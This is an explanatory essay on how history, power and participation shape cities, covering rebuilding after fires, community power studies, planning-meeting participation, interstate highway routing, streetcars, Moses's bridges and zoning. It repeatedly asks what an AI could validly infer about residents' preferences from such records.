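A fire can reset a district as the fall of Rome reset Britain's towns, but on a smaller scale. An invented example shows why a fire might change what owners build. Suppose a plot with an old warehouse is worth $50,000. A modern warehouse would cost $60,000 to build and would make the property worth $90,000, so an owner who replaced the old one would lose $20,000. If all the neighbours rebuilt too, the better surroundings would raise each property to $120,000, and every owner would gain $10,000. But nobody wants to go first, so the old warehouses stay. Once a fire has destroyed them, each owner would gain $30,000 by building a modern warehouse even if no neighbour did, so they all rebuild.

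Lin and Rauch cite Hornbeck and Keniston's finding that property values rose in the Boston neighbourhoods that burned in 1872. Each new building seems to have made its surroundings more attractive, and because so many owners were rebuilding at once, they could take this into account. The district remained at a higher quality afterwards. An AI that had watched owners keep their old buildings before the fire could easily have concluded that the owners preferred them.

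Takeda and Yamagishi list Siodla's 2015 study of San Francisco, which burned after the 1906 earthquake, among those that found lasting effects. These results don't contradict the Japanese ones, because Davis and Weinstein measured each city's population, and a city can regain its old population in quite different buildings. The rebuilding after both fires also gives an AI only partial evidence of what residents valued, because landowners chose the new buildings. A tenant who had liked a cheap room in an old house may have had no say.

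### Does history leave the whole country worse off?

These cases show that history can put people in places they wouldn't otherwise choose, but not how much better off they would be elsewhere. Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, estimated this for the United States with data from 1800 to 2000. In their model, a place's productivity depends on its population now and fifty years earlier:

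productivity = local conditions × (population now)^α₁ × (population 50 years ago)^α₂

They estimate α₁ at 0.19, which means that doubling the population raises productivity by about 14 per cent. Their estimate of α₂ is close to zero. In a similar equation for how pleasant a place is to live in, past population matters more, probably because old housing lasts.

They then simulated a hundred alternative histories. They ranked places by population in 1900 and paired neighbours in the ranking, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati. In each history, every pair had an even chance of swapping their 1900 productivity, and everything else stayed the same. A place that lost 10 per cent of its population in 1900 because of a swap was typically still about 4 per cent smaller a century later. The typical person in 2000 was better off in the real history than in 75 of the 100 alternatives, but the differences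 were moderate. That person was about 8 per cent better off than in the tenth-worst alternative and 2 per cent worse off than in the tenth-best.

With Allen and Donaldson's best estimates, the effects of the swaps fade almost completely by the year 2500. But when they raised α₂ within the range their data allow, the same small swaps led to as many as eight different long-run maps of the country. Average welfare in the best of these was nearly twice that in the worst. However, this result describes the year 3000 and requires a value of α₂ well above their best estimate.

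Bartelme, Li and Velasquez (2025), in *Initial Conditions and the Big Push*, found much smaller effects from a real shock. During the Second World War the American government signed supply contracts worth $183 billion, far more than the country's output in 1940, and half of them lasted seven months or less. Bartelme and colleagues compared counties that received large contracts relative to their size with similar counties that received little or nothing. In counties that began with little manufacturing, the contracts raised population growth by 2.9 per cent per decade from 1930 to 2000, which adds up to about 22 per cent more people. In counties that began with a lot of manufacturing, the gains had mostly disappeared by 2000.

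They also simulated the country without the contracts. Manufacturing in many small counties would have been noticeably higher or lower in 2000, but average real income would have differed by less than a tenth of one per cent.

The two models differ mainly in whether the benefits of size stop at some point. Allen and Donaldson assume that every doubling of population raises productivity by the same percentage, however large the place is. Bartelme and colleagues let the benefit vary, and their data fit best if a county's manufacturing becomes more productive only as it grows from 250 to about 1,500 workers. Above that, another factory makes the county bigger but no more productive, so past events can change where factories are without changing the total much. When they assumed a constant benefit instead, the model fitted their results poorly, and if the benefit was strong enough, the model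 eventually put nearly all American manufacturing in three counties. But the upper limit of 1,500 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 993 workers. Bartelme and colleagues also studied only one kind of shock, and its effects only up to 2000.

If Bartelme and colleagues are right, an AI that treated the present map as good for the country as a whole would make only a small error. It could still be badly wrong about particular places, because some counties gained factories that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

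### Cities, industries and neighbourhoods

Lin and Rauch find that the importance of history depends on the scale. Temporary shocks don't seem to permanently change the fortunes of whole cities or large regions, with a few important exceptions such as the portage towns. They find more evidence of lasting effects on which industries a city has, and more still on who lives in which neighbourhood. They don't think anyone has yet explained this pattern, and say it may partly result from how researchers group the data.

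An AI can therefore take a city's lasting size as moderately good evidence that its location suits people, particularly where the land varies a lot. Even then, it learns more about where people can earn a living than about what they enjoy. On a flat plain, it should infer very little from a city's being in one place rather than twenty miles away. It should also check whether the location still has its original advantage, which the inland towns of medieval France had lost.

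The evidence on industries is more mixed. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's cotton supply, the towns that spun cotton lost population compared with those that worked wool, linen or silk. Lin and Rauch report that the cotton towns were still behind long after the war ended, although the shortage had been temporary. An AI that looked at these towns decades later might have taken their smaller size as a sign that they were poor places for industry. But Davis and Weinstein (2004) found in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* that bombed Japanese cities regained their old mix of industries as well as their populations.

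Differences within cities still reflect conditions that disappeared long ago. Lin and Rauch cite Brooks and Lutz, who found that streetcars still affect land use in Los Angeles, although cars and buses had overtaken them by the late 1910s. In New York, nineteenth-century marshes help predict household incomes in the twenty-first century. House prices in one London parish still reflect a cholera epidemic there in 1854. An AI that took today's prices as a measure of how much people like each street would partly be measuring the effects of that epidemic.

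One plausible reason is that neighbourhoods a mile apart share the same climate, harbour and job market, so natural advantages can't give one much of an edge over another. Lee and Lin, whose work the review also covers, found support for this. Rich and poor households have stayed in much the same areas of Los Angeles, where the terrain varies, while in Dallas, which is flat, the pattern changes considerably from one decade to the next. An AI that found rich households on the hills of Los Angeles could reasonably infer that people like living there. In Dallas, it would need maps from several decades to infer much from where the rich live.

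## Whose wants do city decisions record?

History can explain why a street plan survives, but somebody also chose it, and residents rarely had equal influence over the choice. An AI that uses a city's decisions as evidence of what residents want therefore needs to estimate how much influence each group had. Social scientists have disagreed about how to do this since the 1950s, largely because researchers who used different methods kept finding that different groups held power.

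### Asking who is powerful and watching who wins

For *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta, the sociologist Floyd Hunter collected the names of more than 175 prominent residents, had a local panel choose the forty most influential, and interviewed many of them about one another. Businessmen were the largest group. They knew each other well, and Hunter concluded that a small circle of them settled the city's main policies before elected officials acted.

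The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that asking who runs a city assumes that somebody does. People may also name someone who has a reputation for power but little actual power.

Robert Dahl, another political scientist, studied decisions instead. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and counted people as influential if they got proposals adopted or blocked. Apart from a few officials, such as the mayor, those who prevailed in one area had little influence in the others. Dahl concluded that influence was unequal but dispersed, a view known as pluralism.

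An AI that learned from council minutes would be using Dahl's method, and an episode in the book shows how that method can go wrong. Mayor Richard Lee appointed a Citizens Action Commission, which included leading businessmen, to oversee redevelopment. The commission never vetoed a proposal Lee brought to it, so by Dahl's measure it had little influence. But Dahl also describes Lee as skilled at judging in advance what the members would accept, so the record might show no vetoes even if the commission could have blocked any proposal.

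Today's councils leave similar records. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used language models to analyse more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. They found that 87 per cent of votes were unanimous and only about 1 per cent failed. Leaving out procedural or ceremonial votes made hardly any difference. Council members may agree about most things, or they may drop a proposal before the vote if it would lose. Either way, an AI would learn little about influence by counting who won.

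### Issues that never reach a vote

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, noted that sociologists regularly found power centralised while political scientists regularly found it dispersed, and they blamed the methods of both. They accepted the criticisms of Hunter, but argued that Dahl had missed the power to confine public debate to safe subjects. In their example, a professor resolves to raise a complaint at a faculty meeting but says nothing, perhaps because they fear looking disloyal or expect the proposal to disappear into a committee. The minutes would record no conflict. Stone (2006) describes their approach as a third way, "neither elitist nor pluralist".

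In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes added that power can shape what people want, so that they never form the complaint. This would mislead an AI in a different way. Tenants who keep quiet about a highway out of fear still want it gone and may say so in an anonymous survey, but those whose wants have been shaped by others would sincerely answer that they like it.

Pluralists objected that a non-event proves nothing. Countless things fail to happen in every city, and a researcher who already believes in a hidden elite can attribute any of them to that elite. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Dahl's two critics conceded part of this, accepting that researchers who can't find even a covert grievance must presume that people agree. Lukes rejected that limit because the most effective use of power might leave no grievance to find. But he then needed another way to show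 what people would have wanted or done if nobody had exercised power over them.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several large employers. The company hardly had to fight regulation. For years it avoided taking a clear position, and people who might have demanded a law held back because they expected the company to object. Crenson also found, across dozens of American cities, that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Hunter's question therefore still has some value, since a reputation for power can deter people even if nobody tests it.

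Polsby answered that Gary's residents might have cared more about jobs than about clean air. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, which is reasonable but leaves open how much pay they would give up to avoid it. Gary's residents may have wanted clean air as much as their neighbours did but feared they would lose more to get it, because they depended on one company. So the thirteen-year delay is poor evidence that they wanted it less.

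John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) instead follows one place over time, a poor coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee where a British-owned company had acquired most of the land in the late nineteenth century. Residents seldom protested. Miners who complained could lose both their jobs and their company houses, and after the defeat of earlier strikes people expected little from another attempt. When some residents gained allies and formed their own organisations in the 1970s, they began to challenge the owners over land, taxes and strip mining, which suggests that they had not been content before.

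Miners had gone on strike and rebelled long before those organisers arrived, which counts against the objection that the organisers brought the discontent with them. Gaventa's and Crenson's cases are better evidence that power suppresses complaints than that it creates wants. In the valley, at least, some people seem to have had the grievance all along and acted on it when the risk fell.

### What coalitions build

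Hidden power can explain what a city fails to do, but an AI studying a map mostly sees what the city did. In *Urban Fortunes* (1987), the sociologists John Logan and Harvey Molotch proposed an explanation for what cities do, developing Molotch's earlier idea of the city as a "growth machine". They distinguish a place's use value to the people who live there from its exchange value to those who profit from its land. Landowners, developers and banks gain when more people and firms compete for the same land, and local newspapers and utilities gain customers. These groups may fight over which side of town gets a new road, but they agree that the city should grow.

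Logan and Molotch therefore expect a city to build whatever makes its land more profitable, such as airports, convention centres, stadiums and office districts, even when this leaves residents worse off. They also expect public arguments to be more about where growth should go than about whether the city should grow. An AI that recorded only these arguments would see several groups winning and losing, much as Dahl did, and could wrongly conclude that everyone wanted growth.

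In *Regime Politics* (1989), Clarence Stone returned to Atlanta, the city Hunter had studied, to ask how its leaders got things done. A mayor has votes and legal authority, but usually lacks the money and organisation that large projects need. Stone uses the word "regime" for a lasting, informal arrangement through which officials and private groups combine their resources. In Atlanta, white downtown business leaders could supply money and organisation, and the black middle class could supply votes. Their coalition produced expressways, a rail system and a larger airport. Its black members also gained, for example through public contracts, but poorer residents had few resources to offer and got much less.

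Regime theory predicts that a city will build what its available partners can help deliver. Business partners make downtown projects likely, while a city with strong non-profit builders and well-organised tenants should produce more cheap housing. Maynard Jackson became Atlanta's mayor in 1974 with support from neighbourhood groups, but came to cooperate with business leaders, who had more to contribute to large projects. A mayor might want cheap housing as much as an airport and still build only the airport, because banks and airlines will help with it. So an AI shouldn't assume that the order in which a city builds things matches even its most powerful official's priorities.

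### Who speaks at planning meetings

After decades of developer-friendly politics and demolition for urban renewal, many American local governments gave neighbours more say over new building. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) studied who takes part. They read the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017, and recorded every comment on proposals to build more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

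| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Average years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Average share of elections voted in | 50.2% | 27.2% |

The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records in one town, Arlington. Renters were 39 per cent of the town's population but only 22 per cent of the 85 speakers.

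Across all the towns, 63 per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing and 14.6 per cent supported it. Einstein and colleagues compared this with a 2010 referendum on Chapter 40B. This state law lets developers bypass local zoning in towns with little affordable housing if enough of their new homes are affordable. In the towns they studied, 56 per cent of voters chose to keep the law. Even in Cambridge, where 80 per cent voted to keep it, only 40 per cent of comments supported new housing.

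The comparison probably exaggerates how unrepresentative the speakers' opinions were, because the two groups answered different questions. Many people favour affordable housing in general but oppose a particular building on their street, as Einstein and colleagues themselves argue. Some of the residents who stayed at home would have opposed the projects too, though the minutes alone can't show how many.

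An AI that gave more weight to comments from women and younger people would hardly correct the imbalance, because age and sex did little to predict which speakers opposed housing. The larger problem is that neighbours have more reason to come than the people who would benefit. Neighbours bear the noise and traffic of a new building, while each person who benefits from slightly lower rents gains very little from any one project, and the building's future tenants may still live in another town.

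The objections can change what a city builds. In Worcester, a developer proposed 36 condominiums, cut the number to 24 after neighbours complained, and withdrew the plan when they complained again. An AI that later studied a map of Worcester would see no sign of the people who might have lived in those condominiums. Einstein and colleagues chose their two detailed cases partly because the minutes were unusually full, so the cases illustrate how objections can work but don't measure how often they succeed. But in a separate survey of 115 mayors, 60 per cent said that a small group with strong views influenced housing development more than majority opinion did.

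Martin and Venugopal found a similar imbalance at council meetings in California, where 62 per cent of speakers were white and not Hispanic, compared with 46 per cent of other registered voters. California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022), published by a group that campaigns for more housing, describes research that found a similar racial imbalance at San Francisco hearings. Making meetings easier to attend may not be enough to correct the imbalance. When California cities stopped letting people speak by telephone or video, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change.

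Some of the inequality may have public support. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. But that preference is about whose voice should count, so an AI can't learn from it how much renters want new homes.

### Does national policy follow the affluent?

National surveys include people who don't attend meetings as well as those who do, so researchers can compare each group's answers with what the government later does. The political scientist Martin Gilens did this for 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each policy, he estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

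Support from every group predicted adoption, but the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlated at 0.94, so policy could follow one group and match the other by coincidence. Gilens therefore looked only at policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among these, support at the 90th percentile still predicted adoption, while support at the 10th or 50th percentile made almost no difference. Gilens and Benjamin Page used another method in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

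The political scientist Peter Enns replied in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that the middle class still mostly gets what it wants. He found that even when the middle class and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that policy doesn't match middle-class preferences often enough to keep those voters satisfied. Even if it did, an AI that inferred middle-class preferences from policy would be right only while the affluent happened to share them.

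Enns (2026) has since challenged the finding itself in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. The paper argues that looking only at disagreements produced a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines the parts.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
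|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the policy with 40 points more support in both groups has a 20-point higher chance of adoption. I built the table so that the government gives both groups' support equal weight and then adds 40 points to any policy the affluent like more.

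Across all four policies, though, the best-fitting line relating the poor's support to the chance of adoption is flat. The line for the affluent rises by 0.8 points for each point of support. A researcher who saw only these lines would conclude that the government ignores the poor.

Enns simulated a government that responded equally to people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles but otherwise matched Gilens's data. Gilens's method estimated a response of −0.01 to the poorer group and 0.49 to the richer one, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. When Enns adjusted for the general advantage of policies that the affluent like more, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 and 0.31.

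This doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence. Enns also simulated a government that followed only the affluent, and the corrected methods still found a response to the poor, because the groups' preferences are so similar. Enns concludes that these data can't show which income group the government follows. An AI with only the same surveys and laws could not work out how much influence each group has either.

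Policies are still more likely to be adopted when the affluent like them more, and this needs explaining. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026) whether the political conclusion had changed much, since it still seems that rich people rule. Enns answered that the pattern may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, only 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, so a better chance of passing that cut would hardly have served most affluent people. Business groups or the very rich may have wanted such policies. The surveys can't measure the very rich, since a family at the 90th percentile earned only about $155,000 in 2022.

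Enns found that support among the public as a whole predicts whether a policy is adopted, after allowing for the positions of business groups. An AI can therefore learn something from national policy about what Americans broadly want. But the surveys cover only the proposals that pollsters asked about, so they can't show what powerful groups kept off the agenda.

### What can an AI infer from silence?

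About one in 1,000 registered voters speaks at a council meeting in a given year, according to Martin and Venugopal. The others' silence doesn't mean that they approve of everything the council does. It is stronger evidence of approval if they would have been likely to speak when they objected.

Suppose a contented town never protests, and an aggrieved town protests with probability 0.8 if protest is safe and might work. Silence is then five times as likely from a contented town as from an aggrieved one (1/0.2). If one employer can dismiss and evict anyone who complains, an aggrieved town might protest with probability 0.1. Silence is then only about 1.1 times as likely from a contented town (1/0.9), so it provides almost no evidence of contentment.

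To learn these probabilities, an AI needs evidence beyond the silence itself. It could compare similar towns where objecting carries different risks, as Crenson did, or see what happens in one town when the risk falls, as Gaventa did. It could also compare what people say in public with how they vote in private. If residents know about a proposal, can object safely and have some chance of succeeding, but still stay silent, their silence is reasonable evidence that they don't mind the proposal much. Even then, their wants may have adjusted to what they expect to get.

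Those conditions often fail for ordinary reasons. In many Massachusetts towns, officials mail notice of a planning hearing to the owners of neighbouring property. A tenant next door may say nothing because the letter went to the landlord.

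## Did highways, zoning and lending maps reflect what residents wanted?

Residents' silence may be weak evidence of what they wanted, but old plans, court cases and census returns often show who gained from a decision and who fought it. Researchers have used these records to check what a city's map seems to show about its residents' preferences. They have learned most from urban highways, because American officials built so many so quickly.

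### How the interstates got their routes

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised more than 70,000 kilometres of interstate highway, and states could not spend the federal money on railways instead until Congress changed the rules in 1973. Valenzuela-Casasempere (2026) explains in *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* that the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost and left the routes to state and local officials. A finished highway is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought it was worth its full cost. If a section through a city centre cost $100 million, the state paid only $10 million, so it had reason to build if it expected $11 million in benefits. An AI that assumed the state had paid the full price would infer benefits of at least $100 million, about nine times what the state expected.

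In *The Interstates Did Not Need Villains; They Had Criteria*, an essay adapted from a history of planning, García (2026) paraphrases the federal standard for choosing routes. Officials were to minimise construction costs, maximise traffic capacity, and connect the centre to the suburbs in the least travel time. Land was cheapest in older, poorer neighbourhoods, whose residents were also least able to resist. In García's view, nobody had to target these neighbourhoods, because applying the criteria led officials to choose them in one city after another.

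Valenzuela Casasempere's evidence suggests that the criteria weren't the whole explanation. In 1955 the federal government published suggested urban routes in the Yellow Book. Its engineers wanted to keep costs low and mostly followed main roads, but the states didn't have to follow their plan. People who lived within two kilometres of the highways that states actually built were more likely to be Black, earned less and had cheaper homes. Residents along routes that the engineers planned but nobody built showed no such differences. The burden on poorer and Black neighbourhoods came from the states' departures from the plan. *Highway Site Selection and Race* (Valenzuela Casasempere, 2023) attributes the racial pattern to state officials pursuing their own aims rather than to a federal agenda. In Miami, for example, planners rejected a route along an abandoned railway and sent Interstate 95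 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black business and cultural life.

In 1950, about 456,000 people lived in homes that interstate construction would destroy between 1956 and 1970. At first, tenants received no help with moving. Valenzuela-Casasempere linked census records to death records and compared displaced people with neighbours who had lived 100 to 200 metres from the new road. The displaced died about a month earlier on average and ended up in worse neighbourhoods. States later began paying tenants up to $200 toward the move, which seems to have removed the effect on lifespan. Federal policymakers had originally left out relocation payments because they feared the total would be too high, but someone who knew only the original policy might have concluded that moving was only a small burden on tenants.

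### Which neighbourhoods stopped them?

Protests against urban highways, known as the freeway revolts, spread to at least 50 American cities. Congress responded in the 1960s by requiring public hearings and reviews of harm to the environment and historic places. According to Access Magazine (2015), the new laws gave opponents grounds to sue, which shifted power toward citizens and local governments.

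*Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) examined whether the protests changed where states built freeways. For each small census area, Brinkman and Lin measured the distance to the nearest freeway in the 1955 plan and to the nearest one that states built. If every state had followed the plan exactly, the two distances would have had a correlation of 1. In central neighbourhoods the correlation was 0.85 for freeways that opened between 1955 and 1957, but it had fallen to 0.68 by 1993. It fell much less in the suburbs. Brinkman and Lin found little evidence that planners had just built the easy sections first, since hardly anyone had expected the protests.

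Some residents could use the new rights more effectively than others. Brinkman and Lin found that later freeways increasingly went through neighbourhoods that were less dense, more Black and less educated. In Nashville, García writes, Interstate 40 took 650 homes and 27 apartment buildings and cut a Black commercial district in two. Residents and Fisk University challenged the route in federal court and lost. An AI that compared Nashville's North Side with a district that had escaped a highway might infer that only the second district had objected. It would do better to compare the built roads with the 1955 plan, because departures from the plan often occurred where somebody had influence. It would still have to find out whether residents had kept the road out or state officials had wanted it somewhere else.

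Brinkman and Lin also estimated how freeways affected the places beside them. A freeway shortens journeys to work, but it brings noise and pollution and cuts streets in two. People near the city centre already live close to many jobs, so they should gain little from the faster journeys and suffer most of the harm. People in the suburbs should gain more. Brinkman and Lin tested this using population changes from 1950 to 2010 in 64 metropolitan areas.

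| Distance from the city centre | Population growth one mile from a freeway, compared with right beside it |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5 miles | 27% higher |
| 2.5 to 5 miles | 13% higher |
| 5 to 10 miles | 14% lower |
| Over 10 miles | 7% lower (not clearly different from zero) |

States might have put freeways in central neighbourhoods that were going to decline anyway. To check this, Brinkman and Lin used a 1947 national plan, drawn to connect distant cities, and the routes of early explorers. Neither should be related to a particular neighbourhood's prospects. This method gave an even larger estimate of the harm near city centres, though a much less precise one.

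They then built a model of Chicago in which being next to a freeway made a neighbourhood 18 per cent less attractive, not counting its access to jobs. Removing this harm while keeping the faster journeys would have been worth about 5 per cent of income to the average resident. Half of the harm arose because the freeway was a barrier to short trips. *Urban highways are barriers to social ties* (2024) reports that in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, fewer people follow each other on Twitter across a highway than a comparison model predicts. This is a correlation, and officials may have put some highways where communities were already divided.

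Brinkman and Lin still think that freeways probably brought net benefits to regions or the country as a whole. Weiwu (2024), in *Unequal Access*, modelled 25 large cities and estimated that the interstates raised the welfare of white households by 2.9 per cent and lowered that of Black households by about 1 per cent. If one household in six were Black, the average household would gain about 2.2 per cent. An AI that inferred from the highways that city residents benefited overall would therefore be right, but it would miss the losses to Black households.

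White households moved away from the new highways and toward suburbs with faster journeys to work. Black households hardly moved, mainly because landlords, estate agents and property deeds shut them out of most suburbs. An AI that looked only at who moved could also easily infer, wrongly, that Black households minded the noise less. Weiwu found that they did move toward better access to jobs within the areas open to them. In a version of Weiwu's model where Black households had the same access to neighbourhoods as white ones, Black households gained 1 per cent from the interstates, and white households gained as much as before.

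*The (Express)Way to Segregation* (Bagagli, 2023) finds that Chicago's expressways increased racial segregation, partly because they changed house prices and racial groups had different incomes. *Highways and segregation* (Mahajan, 2023) finds that interstates led people across the country to sort along racial lines. Highways therefore partly determine who lives beside them today, so the makeup of those neighborhoods isn't independent evidence of who wanted the highways.

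### Taking highways down

Even when residents have enough influence to remove an old highway, the decision can be unsettled. San Francisco voters chose to rebuild the Central Freeway in 1997, to replace part of it with a boulevard in 1998, and to keep the boulevard plan in 1999. Cervero, Kang and Shively (2009) studied this conversion and the removal of the city's Embarcadero Freeway, and found that nearby homes generally gained value while traffic suffered only modestly. The price gains are good evidence that people prefer living there without the freeway. But higher prices benefit owners, and a tenant forced out by rising rent may regret the change.

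Several highway removals made progress in 2026. A boulevard replaced an expressway in Fall River, Massachusetts, freeing about 20 acres for development (MilNeil, 2026, *Gov. Healey Cuts the Ribbon On Fall River's Waterfront Highway-to-Boulevard Conversion*). In November, workers in Syracuse began to demolish an elevated highway that had torn through a thriving Black neighbourhood in the 1960s (Jefferson, 2026, *State Shuts I-81 Ramp*). The main viaduct should start coming down in 2027 (Willis, 2026, *Shifting traffic and a new roundabout coming soon as I-81 project progresses*).

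The money for highway removal is small compared with the money for roads. Weiwu notes that the federal infrastructure law of 2021 provided $550 billion and set aside $1 billion to reconnect communities that highways had divided. Bowen (2026) reports in *State budget gives $4.5M to reconnect San Diego communities divided by freeways* that California selected San Diego and neighbouring National City for its own reconnection programme in 2024 but didn't fund the programme until 2026, when the area received $4.5 million. A temporary extension keeps the 2021 law running only until December 11, 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that the extension cut money for public transport and left highway programmes unchanged.

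Houston plans to widen its downtown highways and will take 1,067 apartments and 168 houses to do it. García puts the cost at $13 billion. A city can get money to widen a highway much more easily than to replace it with a boulevard, so the fact that few cities have removed highways is weak evidence that few would like to.

### Did General Motors kill the streetcar?

Americans often attribute the car's dominance to a conspiracy. In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a Senate subcommittee, accused General Motors of destroying the country's electric streetcars to sell buses and cars. The company had invested in National City Lines, which bought transit systems in dozens of cities and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. In 1949 a jury convicted General Motors and several suppliers of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses, fuel and tyres to these systems, but acquitted them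 of conspiring to control the transit business itself.

If Snell was right, the abandoned streetcar routes reflect what a few companies wanted. But the timing doesn't fit well, because streetcar ridership had peaked in the early 1920s and National City Lines dates from 1936. Cliff Slater argued in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (1997) that buses had become cheaper to run on many routes, and that transit companies would have switched without pressure. London and Paris also scrapped their trams, though General Motors didn't control their transit systems.

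Fare rules did much of the early damage to streetcar companies. City franchises often fixed the fare at five cents, which lost half its real value as consumer prices doubled between 1914 and 1920. Many companies were bankrupt by 1919. Franchises also commonly required companies to pave the street around their tracks, which motorists then used for free. Riders and voters fought higher fares because they wanted cheap travel, not because they wanted streetcars to disappear. But companies that couldn't raise fares put off repairs, and the worse service drove passengers away.

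People also wanted cars, and by 1929 Americans had registered about 23 million. When Los Angeles banned daytime parking downtown in 1920, merchants lost so much trade that the city relaxed the rule within weeks. These facts are strong evidence that many people preferred to drive under the conditions they faced, but weaker evidence that they preferred a city in which everyone drove, because cars blocked the tracks and slowed the streetcars.

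Suppose a thousand people ride a streetcar that takes 20 minutes. Driving is always 10 minutes faster than the streetcar, but every hundred cars add 2 minutes to everyone's journey, whether by car or streetcar. Once they all switch to driving to save time, the journey takes 30 minutes. An AI that saw them choose cars would correctly infer that each of them would rather drive than take the streetcar through the traffic, but it would be wrong to infer that they preferred the 30-minute drive to their original 20-minute streetcar ride.

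The conspiracy probably sped up the change in some cities, and the conviction shows that the companies broke the law. But an AI would be more wrong to attribute the loss of the streetcars mainly to corporate power than to people's wish to drive.

### Robert Moses's bridges

The same mistake is possible with a single object. Robert Moses, an unelected official, ran New York's largest public works for more than three decades. Some of the bridges over his Long Island parkways left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for a bus. In the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Moses had built them low to keep poor and Black people, who depended on buses, away from places like Jones Beach, a large public park. The claim came from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which relied on the recollections of one of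 Moses's associates.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this reading in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). New York already banned buses and lorries from its parkways, as other states did, so higher bridges would not have let buses through. Low bridges were also cheaper and suited the rural look that parkway designers wanted. Buses could still reach Jones Beach on other roads. Joerges didn't deny that Moses held racist views, but argued that the bridges were poor evidence of them.

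Suppose that an official who wanted to exclude buses would have built low bridges with probability 0.9, and one who only wanted to save money on a road without buses would have done so with probability 0.6. With these invented figures, the low bridges are only 1.5 times as likely under the first motive, so they add little support for Winner's reading. Most of the confidence in that reading has to come from the associate's testimony.

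In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and on similar parkways nearby. Clearance averaged about nine feet on the Southern State and a little over ten on the others. The other parkways also banned buses, so the ban doesn't explain the difference. Moses's associate had explained the low bridges by saying that a later government could repeal a ban but would find it hard to rebuild the bridges. Campanella's measurements make this explanation more plausible but don't prove it, because the projects may have differed in other, unknown ways.

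Moses's highways are better evidence than his low bridges of how he treated people without influence, because the record includes an alternative he rejected. García recounts that Moses knew he could send the Cross Bronx Expressway slightly further south, through industrial land with fewer homes, but chose a route that displaced between 40,000 and 60,000 people. An AI that has learned to distrust the status quo will need evidence of this kind, or it may start to infer bad intent where there was none.

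### Whose wishes does a zoning code record?

A zoning code sets out what owners may build in each part of a city, so it looks much more like a deliberate statement of what people want than a bridge does. Some early codes stated their purpose openly. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) lists nine cities, including Atlanta, Baltimore and St. Louis, that passed zoning laws based on race in the 1910s. The Supreme Court ruled against Louisville's law in 1917. Many neighbourhoods then wrote racial restrictions into property deeds, and these restrictions survived court challenges until 1948.

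Later zoning codes didn't mention race, so researchers have to look for its influence in where cities drew zone boundaries. Allison Shertzer, Tate Twinam and Randall Walsh did this for Chicago's first comprehensive code, from 1923. Officials had surveyed existing land use before the city drew up the code, which let the researchers compare places with similar buildings but different residents. In *Race, Ethnicity, and Discriminatory Zoning* (2016), they report that the city was more likely to zone land for industry where more members of racial and ethnic minorities lived. Without the survey, an observer might have supposed that these residents had accepted factories in return for jobs close to home, or that the factories had been there first.

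In a second study, in 2018, the three researchers found that the 1923 zoning code may explain where Chicago's shops and factories are now better than either geography or transport does. Zoning lasts partly because people build to fit it. Once a factory stands on a block, few people want to build houses beside it, and whoever writes the next code can accurately describe the block as industrial.

Zoning also reflects what some residents want. The political scientist Jessica Trounstine examined votes on ballot measures in several Californian cities and found that whiter precincts gave more support to restrictions on development. In *Segregation by Design* (2018), she also found that cities that adopted zoning early later became more segregated than other cities. A suburb's rule allowing only detached houses on large plots may reflect its voters' wishes quite accurately. But the people who would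 have lived there if apartments were allowed vote elsewhere, so even a fair local vote would leave them out.

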